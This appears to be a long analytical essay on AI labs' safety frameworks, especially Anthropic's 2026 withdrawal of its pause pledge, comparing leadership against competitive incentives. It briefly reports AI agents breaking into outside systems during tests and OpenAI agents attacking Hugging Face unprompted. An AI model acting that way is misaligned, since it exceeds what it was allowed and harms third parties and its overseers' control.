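| 2.2, May 2025 | When a model in training reached a level whose required security was not ready | If a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, while acknowledging the risk and pressing the US government to regulate |
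| 3.0, February 2026 | When it had a significant lead, or when every relevant competitor had strong safeguards and its own fell short | Outside these two cases, Anthropic had not promised to delay |

The last two versions differ mainly in what Anthropic must do when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic had to pause unless it identified a reckless rival. Under version 3.0, it has to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met, and in that case it can now continue.

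### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It said that if it is in the lead, it will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

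Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals for security and other precautions. It promised to grade its progress in public and to try not to lower a goal merely because it had missed it. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and Anthropic has removed important details from the public version. No Anthropic model met that description when the policy came out.

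One new rule limits Amodei directly. He and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable. Anthropic made it easier to argue that risks are acceptable because careless rivals' models are dangerous anyway, but if their case depends heavily on that argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

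Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### Why Anthropic says it changed the policy

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had become less interested in regulating AI. One company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed for more capable models. For example, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

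Anthropic did have trouble applying the thresholds. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether the risk was high, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

Anthropic could still apply the old clause despite the ambiguity. Under version 2.2, it had to treat a model as dangerous if it couldn't show otherwise, and in May 2025 it activated its level 3 protections on that basis. At higher levels, the same rule could have made Anthropic pause over a model that later proved harmless, with little evidence to persuade anyone else to stop. This would matter much less if its rivals paused too, so the argument from measurement depends partly on the argument from competition.

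In the policy, Anthropic openly argues from competition, using indispensability reasoning. It wrote that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

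Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, gives a fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Speaking for himself, he says the change was mainly about fixing design flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

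Karnofsky also thought the clause was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have badly damaged the company, and he felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable call. This problem would exist even without careless rivals, because any rule under which an honest finding harms the company gives testers a motive to avoid that finding. However, Anthropic could have dealt with it by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The new outside reviewers can criticise a Risk Report, but they can't stop a release.

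Anthropic could also have kept the clause and used its exception for reckless rivals if needed. Karnofsky thought this might not have been wrong, but he rejected it for two reasons. Staff would have had two incompatible plans, and other companies would have concluded from a last-minute change that they could scrap commitments as soon as those became inconvenient. His concern about timing is reasonable, though rivals could draw much the same lesson from a change made two years early.

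Indispensability reasoning was probably the main reason Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise with one that depends on competitors. Experience with the thresholds helps explain the timing and most of the other changes. The new promise to delay when Anthropic is well ahead fits this reading, although it constrains Anthropic little as long as the company decides for itself whether it has a lead.

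### Rollback or breach?

One reason to call the change a breach is how Anthropic presented the clause. It called the policy a public commitment and told the British government that the pause was the policy's most notable feature. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also describes the first version as a commitment to pause. A critic could add that in 2023 Anthropic expected to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, and that there was no emergency in February 2026. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself.

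But Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy. Under the rules in force, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose any change, and the board had to approve it after consulting the trust. The 2023 text described only "most" updates as likely to be small. More importantly, nobody has identified anything Anthropic did that the clause prohibited at the time, such as continuing to train a model when it should have paused. Karnofsky's account suggests that Anthropic changed the rule before it applied.

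The withdrawal is therefore a rollback. Anyone who joined or supported Anthropic because of the pause clause could still feel misled, since a promise protects people mainly while it is easy to keep if the company can cancel it before it becomes hard.

### Two changes before a 2025 release

At least twice in 2025, Anthropic had changed its rules shortly before they would apply. In 2023 it had promised to define its level 4 tests before training any level 3 model. It dropped this commitment on 31 March 2025, saying that danger thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, and activated its level 3 protections less than two months later. The March update also added two new thresholds for more dangerous models, so Anthropic had done part of what it originally promised.

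The second change was more disputed. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the level 3 standard. The standard still required Anthropic to stop its own employees from stealing model weights, but a footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. This left out the employees best placed to steal them. Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

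Nine months later, Karnofsky said the reason was that staff had never agreed on what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it had never required that. If he is right, Anthropic used the footnote to settle a question it should have settled before making the promise. The choice of meaning mattered because he thought the company would probably have met the easier standard without one of its main new security measures, a limit on how much data could leave its systems.

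This was also a rollback, assuming that Anthropic met the narrower standard. Counting the 2026 withdrawal, Anthropic had weakened or removed three requirements when the models they covered were close. This repeated timing suggests that its commitments are least secure shortly before they apply.

By May 2025, Anthropic had also dropped a less noticed promise from its policy, to arrange the company's finances to support a pause, though the policy still called for exercises to prepare staff for one. A company that hasn't planned for the cost of a pause will find it harder to pause, whatever its chief executive believes.

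### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic has acted on some of its principles to its own disadvantage. When it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, it lost a contract and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Before any rival had agreed to do the same, Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving employee-like access to outside evaluators, who may find things that embarrass the company. The first evaluators were in place by mid-October.

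In the summer of 2026 Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, in which models learn by trial and error, for several weeks. Its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, so it had an urgent practical reason to stop. Still, Anthropic lost time at the frontier by pausing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei disclosed a training delay on 30 November, which may have been a bigger setback.

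These acts make it hard to argue that Anthropic abandoned the pause clause because it puts money before everything else. They fit indispensability reasoning better. Refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic revenue, and admitting evaluators meant giving up some secrecy, but neither required the company to let a rival overtake it. The old clause could have stopped Anthropic for years. The summer pause is a partial exception, though it lasted only a few weeks and the old clause might have required a much longer one.

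### Why Amodei called for a slowdown

Seven months after withdrawing the promise to pause alone, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), described Anthropic's strategy as a middle way between not building AI, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which would be reckless. Anthropic had tried to show that a careful company could succeed, so that others would compete on safety.

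He now thought this was not enough, because precautions needed time to catch up with what models could do. Two developments had convinced him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could speed up progress beyond people's ability to control it, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with bad aims might create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

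Amodei's case for slowing down is more about gaining time than about who leads. He argued that researchers can learn how AI goes wrong by studying current models, so an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to keep making technical progress while outsiders checked that they had taken enough care, and he did not ask for a halt to training.

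The plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would admit permanent evaluators to check its training as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law might otherwise prevent such agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. To stop China from pulling ahead in the meantime, Amodei backed restrictions on its access to advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft.

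The essay is consistent with the February rollback in that Amodei committed Anthropic to taking only the first step on its own, and that step doesn't require it to slow down. But he was more hopeful about coordination than Karnofsky, who had thought it implausible that the rest of the industry would slow down and expected some companies just behind the frontier to treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Both may have been partly right. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the essay within a day, but Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

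### Criticism from staff and outsiders

Days before the essay, researchers at Anthropic had warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. Jacob Coxon resigned that month, and Alberto credits his departure with bringing worries about safety into the mainstream. Coxon complained that executives soften their language in public, which would mean that their public statements understate their concern. If this applies to Amodei, he was even more worried than he seemed when Anthropic withdrew the pause clause, and a lack of concern is even less likely to explain the withdrawal.

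Karnofsky reports that Anthropic staff debated whether the new roadmap would push them as hard as the old commitments had. He was fairly optimistic, because he thought the old policy worked mostly by making a goal public and well known within the company. Missing a goal would still embarrass Anthropic and affect performance reviews. He conceded that this was a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training.

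Anthropic has promised not to impose agreements that discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Employees who are free to speak will probably criticise their company more, so the amount of public criticism is a poor way to compare Anthropic with a company that has silenced people, as OpenAI did through its exit agreements until 2024.

Outside critics were more suspicious of Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company loses least from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. Karpf's main objection, that the industry should not regulate itself, applies even if Amodei is sincere. Using embedded evaluators only partly addresses this objection, because a company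 that invites them can also limit what they see.

### The best grade and the withdrawn promise

Anthropic got the best grade of the five companies in July 2026, five months after one of the most criticised rollbacks in the industry. It could still score well because it had promised more than most. The clause it withdrew was much stronger than anything in xAI's early frameworks, and the remaining policy was detailed enough to impress the index's reviewers. Amodei's concern may help explain why Anthropic made such a demanding promise, but it didn't stop the company from withdrawing the promise once the disadvantages of keeping it became clear.

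Checks on Amodei's power did not preserve the pledge either. He could not change the policy alone, but the board approved the change. A board can stop a chief executive from dropping a promise for bad reasons, but not if the directors find those reasons convincing. Karnofsky's role also makes it hard to infer Amodei's beliefs from the decision, because a different chief executive advised by the same staff might well have done the same.

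Asking what Amodei would do if a careless rival was close behind would have been more useful for predicting Anthropic's conduct in 2023 than asking how worried he was. The same question applies to the promise that replaced the pause clause. Under that promise, if Anthropic pulls well ahead of its competitors, it must delay its models until it can make a strong case that they are safe, and Anthropic itself decides whether it is far enough ahead.

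## Separating the leader from the incentives

Researchers cannot directly test whether Anthropic would have kept its pause pledge in 2026 under another chief executive. They have to infer the leader's effect by comparing companies with one another and over time, and the five companies provide few good comparisons.

### Why five companies are not enough

Suppose a researcher wants to explain the companies' scores in the AI Safety Index with four traits: the leader's concern, the leader's control, the business model and how late the company entered the race. The usual tool is a regression, which looks for the numbers a and b₁ to b₄ that best fit this equation:

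score = a + b₁(concern) + b₂(control) + b₃(business model) + b₄(late entry)

The equation has five unknown numbers, and there are five companies. Unless the traits overlap, some set of values will fit any five scores exactly, even random ones, so a perfect fit would not be evidence for the equation.

In fact the traits do overlap.

| Company | Founder-CEO with voting control | Owns a social network | Catching up in 2025–26 | July 2026 score |
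|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No | No | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | No | No | No | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | No | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.65 |

The table's three middle columns are identical, although this simplifies a little, since Google owns YouTube and Anthropic also had to catch up in its early years. Meta and xAI average 0.99 and the other three companies average 2.32, but the data can't show how much of that 1.33-point gap comes from founder control, social networks or late entry. Founder control could account for all of it, or it could have raised the scores by half a point while the other two traits together lowered them by 1.83. Both explanations fit equally well, so the data can't show whether founder control raises or lowers the scores.

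This is an identification problem, in which different explanations predict exactly the same observations. Measuring the same five companies more carefully wouldn't solve it, and using all four editions of the index wouldn't either, because Musk and Zuckerberg had firm control in every one. Including the index's other four companies would add some variety, but it would also add differences in national law, because three are Chinese and one is French.

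### What a constant cannot explain

Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these difficulties, because a trait that stays the same can't by itself explain a change. For example, Zuckerberg's and Musk's control alone can't explain why Meta's score rose in July 2026 while xAI's fell.

Meta had widened its safety framework and begun publishing safety reports on its frontier models. xAI had lost half its founding team and merged with SpaceX. The measurement also changed. xAI did not return the survey, and the Future of Life Institute added indicators for major safety incidents and military work, though the new indicators affect only the grades for current harms.

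Competition in general can't explain why one company's score rose while another's fell, because all five companies faced strong competition throughout the period. To explain the difference by incentives, one would have to identify a pressure that grew at xAI but not at Meta.

A leader's constant traits can still affect how a company responds to change. A chief executive who has always hated delays may do no harm while the company is well ahead, then skip a safety test the first time a rival gets close. The competition explains why the test was skipped at that point, but a more patient leader might have run it.

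### The evidence for incentives

The best evidence that incentives matter is that four companies with very different leaders weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic made its promise depend on whether it has a lead and how careful its rivals are. The other three changed theirs in different ways.

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI still promised to "halt further development" of the most dangerous kind of model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it added an exception for when another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In that case, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.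 Because the halt lasts until safeguards meet a standard, lowering the standard could end it sooner.

Google's promise weakened over several versions of its safety framework. In May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before the right protections were ready, the company would "put on hold" further deployment or development, or adopt additional procedures. In the next version, Google DeepMind (2025) made a hold only one possible response. The rules on acceptable risk in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) don't mention a hold, but they do mention competitors. Google reasons that if similar models are available with few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

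Meta originally promised that "we will stop development" if it couldn't mitigate a critical risk. In the 2026 version, Meta instead promises to "implement the measures outlined in Table 1", which still forbid further development unless safeguards reduce the risk.

| Framework | Promise to stop | How competitors' conduct matters | Limits on that |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halt development at the "Critical" level until safeguards are specified | A rival's poorly protected model can justify weaker safeguards | Confirmation, a public announcement, no meaningful rise in overall risk, more protection than the rival |
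| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No hold in the rules on acceptable risk | Rivals' weak protections make a release seem less risky | Google's own judgement |
| Meta, April 2026 | Continue only if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Not part of the promise | None needed |

OpenAI's exception is the narrowest because outsiders would learn that the company had used it. Google can take its rivals' carelessness into account as part of an ordinary risk assessment. It can also consider its security adequate if it matches the security others apply to similar models.

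Google's reasoning has some merit when the risk is misuse. If a criminal can already get help from one public model, a second model with the same abilities adds little danger. The reasoning doesn't work for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, which adds danger regardless of what rivals have released. Google seems to accept this, since it doesn't list competitors' protections among the factors for judging whether such a model is safe to deploy.

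When several companies have rules like these, the most careless developer can lower everyone's standards. OpenAI may lower its standards to just above that developer's, and Google may then treat both companies' weaker protections as a reason to relax its own. One Future of Life Institute reviewer thought all the developers had adopted some version of this position.

Shared pressure is the simplest explanation for the retreat, since Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree about how dangerous AI is and only one of them has a majority of the votes at his company. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted a similar retreat in July 2024. They argued that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. They based the prediction on economics rather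 than on any particular leader, and it is more persuasive than an explanation invented afterwards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, later gave a similar reason when he told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The companies have other failings in common. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military uses. None of the nine companies in the index had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous, on its flagship model. Almost none had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. Most of the leaders agreed in September 2026 that development should slow down, but the Associated Press identified competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

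But the companies read and copy one another's frameworks, so the four weakened pledges are not independent evidence. OpenAI acknowledged in footnotes that its reporting system parallels one of Anthropic's and that its criteria for choosing risks drew partly on Meta's framework. In December 2025 METR still counted Google among the companies with conditions for halting development. Google published the version of its framework without an explicit hold four months later, two months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge. Google may have been responding to the same pressures as Anthropic or following its example. If it was following Anthropic, the decision by Anthropic's leaders added to the pressure on other companies.

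Not all of the changes were for the worse. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged that the update improved the framework overall, mainly by strengthening the security standard and adding thresholds for less severe risks, though it found the governance section thin. xAI faced much the same competition as the other four companies, yet it added a pause clause in June 2026. It had no earlier clause to weaken, so the retreat may partly reflect which companies had promised most.

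### The evidence for leaders

Meta and xAI are both controlled by their founders, own social networks and need to catch up with competitors, so these factors can't explain why the two companies behave differently. Meta published its first full framework six months before xAI did, and in July 2026 it scored twice as high. If concern alone determined the outcome, xAI would have done better, because Musk is more worried than Zuckerberg. Musk's beliefs about what makes AI safe are a better explanation, but so is Meta's size. Meta has been a public company since 2012 and is used to regulators, so it probably has far more people whose job is to meet deadlines.

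Anthropic and OpenAI are more alike. Both sell access to their models, depend on outside capital and compete for the same customers, and neither has a controlling founder. By December 2026, Anthropic had given METR employee-like access, while OpenAI had given its assessors narrower assignments. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and lost a contract, whereas OpenAI reached an agreement for classified use. Competition should have pushed both companies to accept the Pentagon's terms, so something particular to Anthropic probably explains its refusal. That could have been Amodei, but it could also have been his six co-founders or the staff they hired.

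A decision that one person made against colleagues' advice would be better evidence, since it would show that others under the same pressures at the same company wanted something else. The clearest candidates all fall short. Zuckerberg decided to end American fact-checking with a small circle of colleagues, but this had nothing to do with AI safety, and he seems to have bypassed his policy teams without hearing their objections. A former xAI employee said that Musk pushed to make Grok less restricted, but this is one anonymous account. Toner and Murati testified that Altman said a model could skip the safety board, but bypassing that board broke no public commitment.

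Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators is easier to trace to him than what OpenAI delivered two months later. He made the promise personally and within hours, so another chief executive might well have waited or promised less. Many people, including lawyers and security staff, worked on what OpenAI delivered.

### Why the two causes overlap

Leaders help create the incentives they later face. Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, which gave them money and computing power but also put them under a company that later wanted models in products quickly. Anthropic's founders set it up as a public benefit corporation with a trust that elects most of the board. Musk merged xAI with SpaceX and kept voting control.

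These choices can make it misleading to "control for" a company's funding, as researchers often do by comparing only companies with similar funding. If a leader chose impatient investors who later pushed for an early release, controlling for funding would hide part of the leader's effect. But if the investors were there before the leader's decisions, or would have come whoever was in charge, leaving funding out would give the leader too much blame.

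Companies also choose their leaders. Google replaced Hassabis with Kavukcuoglu, a technical executive already responsible for getting models into products faster. If the laboratory now releases models sooner, he may be the immediate cause, but Google may have chosen him because it wanted faster releases. At OpenAI, employees and Microsoft helped bring Altman back within days, which suggests that a chief executive with very different priorities would have struggled to keep the job.

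Sometimes a breach requires both the leader and the incentives. Suppose a company breaks a promise only when a rival is close behind and its chief executive won't accept a delay. Removing the rival would prevent the breach, and so would replacing the chief executive with someone who would accept a delay, so it makes no sense to ask whether the leader was 40 or 60 percent responsible.

### Weighing the evidence with numbers

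Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. The new odds of one explanation against another equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second.

When a company weakens its pause pledge, its leader may have made the difference, so that another chief executive would have kept the pledge, or almost any chief executive may have weakened it. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an observer starts by thinking the two explanations equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1.

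The observer then learns that three rivals with different leaders weakened their pledges too. Suppose the chance of this is 20 percent if the leader made the difference and 60 percent if incentives did. The odds that the leader made the difference become 1 to 3, so the probability falls from 50 to 25 percent.

Later, a lawsuit uncovers an email in which the chief executive overrules safety staff who wanted to keep the pledge. Suppose the chance of finding such an email was 30 percent if the leader made the difference and 5 percent otherwise. The email then raises the odds that the leader made the difference sixfold, to 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67 percent.

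| What the observer has learned | Probability that the leader made the difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Three rivals also weakened their pledges | 25% |
| The same, and a thorough search found no email | 20% |
| The same, and a search found the email | 67% |

Finding the email changes the conclusion much more than failing to find it, because most leaders don't put such decisions in writing. Political scientists call this kind of evidence a smoking gun.

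The result also depends on whether the rivals copied one another. If copying was common, the others could have followed one leader's decision, so three more weakened pledges would be less surprising even if that leader had made the difference. Raising the 20 percent figure to 40 to reflect this puts the probability at 40 percent before the email and 80 percent after it. Two people who agree on every fact about the pause pledges could therefore still disagree about what caused the retreat.

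### Comparisons that could separate them

The most direct test would be to follow leaders who move between companies, as Bertrand and Schoar did with managers. But none of the five leaders has been chief executive of two frontier developers. Amodei worked at OpenAI and Musk sat on its board, but neither was its chief executive. Alexandr Wang moved from Scale AI to Meta, but Scale AI is mainly a data company. This design may become useful if one laboratory hires another's chief executive.

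A company that changes its leader is more promising, because much else about it stays the same. Google DeepMind changed its leader in August 2026. A researcher could measure how its conduct changed afterward and subtract the average change at OpenAI and Anthropic over the same months, since market conditions would affect all three. To use invented numbers again, suppose Google DeepMind cut the time outside testers get with a model before release from 20 days to 12, while the average at the other two companies fell from 18 days to 15. Subtracting their three-day drop from Google DeepMind's eight-day drop leaves five days that might reflect the new leader.

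This comparison has weaknesses. Kavukcuoglu was already closely involved in releases before he took over, and Pichai remained above him. The change also came during model delays and a run of senior departures, so a worse record might reflect the trouble that led to the change. Altman's dismissal in 2023 was more sudden, which helps rule out such explanations, but he returned within days, so OpenAI had no time to behave differently.

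Researchers can also study what happens when financial pressure changes under the same leader. If a company delays releases for safety before a large funding round but not afterwards, the new investors are a plausible cause. SpaceX's share offering in June 2026 is one such event. xAI's new framework took effect that month with a pause clause but without its numerical limits, so even the direction of any effect is unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI could also be compared, since both planned offerings and OpenAI then postponed its own, but Altman attributed the delay to safety work. If he was sincere, OpenAI's attitude to safety affected its financing as well as the reverse. Companies also choose when to raise money, and many revise their policies first.

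Process tracing means reconstructing a single decision step by step. A researcher would want to know who proposed weakening a commitment, who objected, what they knew about their rivals and whether they considered alternatives. Documents written at the time are the best sources. Karnofsky's essay is unusually detailed about Anthropic's decision, but he led the change and wrote the essay afterwards. It shows that he had argued for a rewrite for about a year, so the idea did not begin as a sudden order from Amodei.

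Lawsuits are a good source of such documents. Musk's case produced years of OpenAI's emails, and California's suit against the company could produce more. But if lawsuits determine which cases get studied, the leaders of the sued companies will look unusually important. For now, process tracing is probably the most useful of these methods, because researchers can use it to learn about a single decision without a large sample.

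### Binding law as a test

A law that applies to every company can show how much choice they had before it passed. Suppose one company publishes its safety reports on time and another is always three weeks late. If the second starts publishing on time as soon as the law requires it, competition can't have made that impossible before, so the company had a choice and made a bad one.

California's Senate Bill 53 is a good test of this because its penalties are small. The maximum fine is $1 million, while Gallagher values OpenAI at $730 billion. If companies change their conduct to avoid the fine, releasing a model before its paperwork was ready can't have been worth much to them, unless they mainly fear the embarrassment of breaking the law.

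The test can't show who used the discretion. A late report could be the fault of a chief executive, a product manager or an understaffed safety team. The companies may also have faced different amounts of commercial pressure. Narrower gaps would count against the claim that competition left companies no choice, but they would not prove that leaders caused the gaps.

Companies' lists of risks have become more alike. Meta's, for example, now includes loss of control, as several of its rivals' already did. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks in its main framework. But it later covered harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators to explain how it complies with California's law and the European Union's code of practice. This suggests that OpenAI chose to leave the subject out of its voluntary rules.

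The law has done less to make companies promise anything demanding. Developers must follow their frameworks but still choose most of what goes into them. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document for the California law, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. OpenAI likewise kept its practices that go beyond the law in its *Preparedness Framework*. The European code calls for measurable risk tiers, yet the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that companies' thresholds were still rarely quantitative.

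Two disputes in February 2026, soon after the California law took effect, show how much room for interpretation remains. OpenAI classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyberattacks but, according to Gallagher, did not clearly apply the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it meant these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. OpenAI's critics have the stronger case, because the framework mentions such autonomy when it describes the risk but not in its list of required safeguards.

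Google updated its Deep Think reasoning mode the same month, and the new version scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on one reasoning benchmark. Google initially said its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro covered the new version. It later said it had run more safety tests, and a week after the update it published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that newer model all along. Google had published the Gemini 3 Pro card on launch day in November, before the law took effect, so its record did not simply improve once the law applied.

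The evidence from the index is mixed. The gap between the highest and lowest scores of the five companies grew from 1.57 points in December 2025 to 2.01 in July 2026, a period that includes the law's first five months. Without xAI, the gap shrank from 1.57 to 1.34. Neither change is a reliable measure of the law's effect, because much of what the reviewers grade has nothing to do with the law, and xAI's missing survey answers probably account for part of the drop in its score.

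By December 2026 the companies differed most clearly where they still had a choice. All five had published a framework, as California requires, but Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators very different access, which neither had to give. We would expect this if discretion mattered. A stronger test would track what companies promise beyond the legal minimum. If Anthropic's voluntary policy shrinks towards its thinner legal document while Amodei is still worried and still in charge, his concern can't explain the change, and incentives become the likelier explanation. If Anthropic keeps the stronger policy while competitors reduce theirs to the minimum, the explanation is more probably its leaders or its staff.
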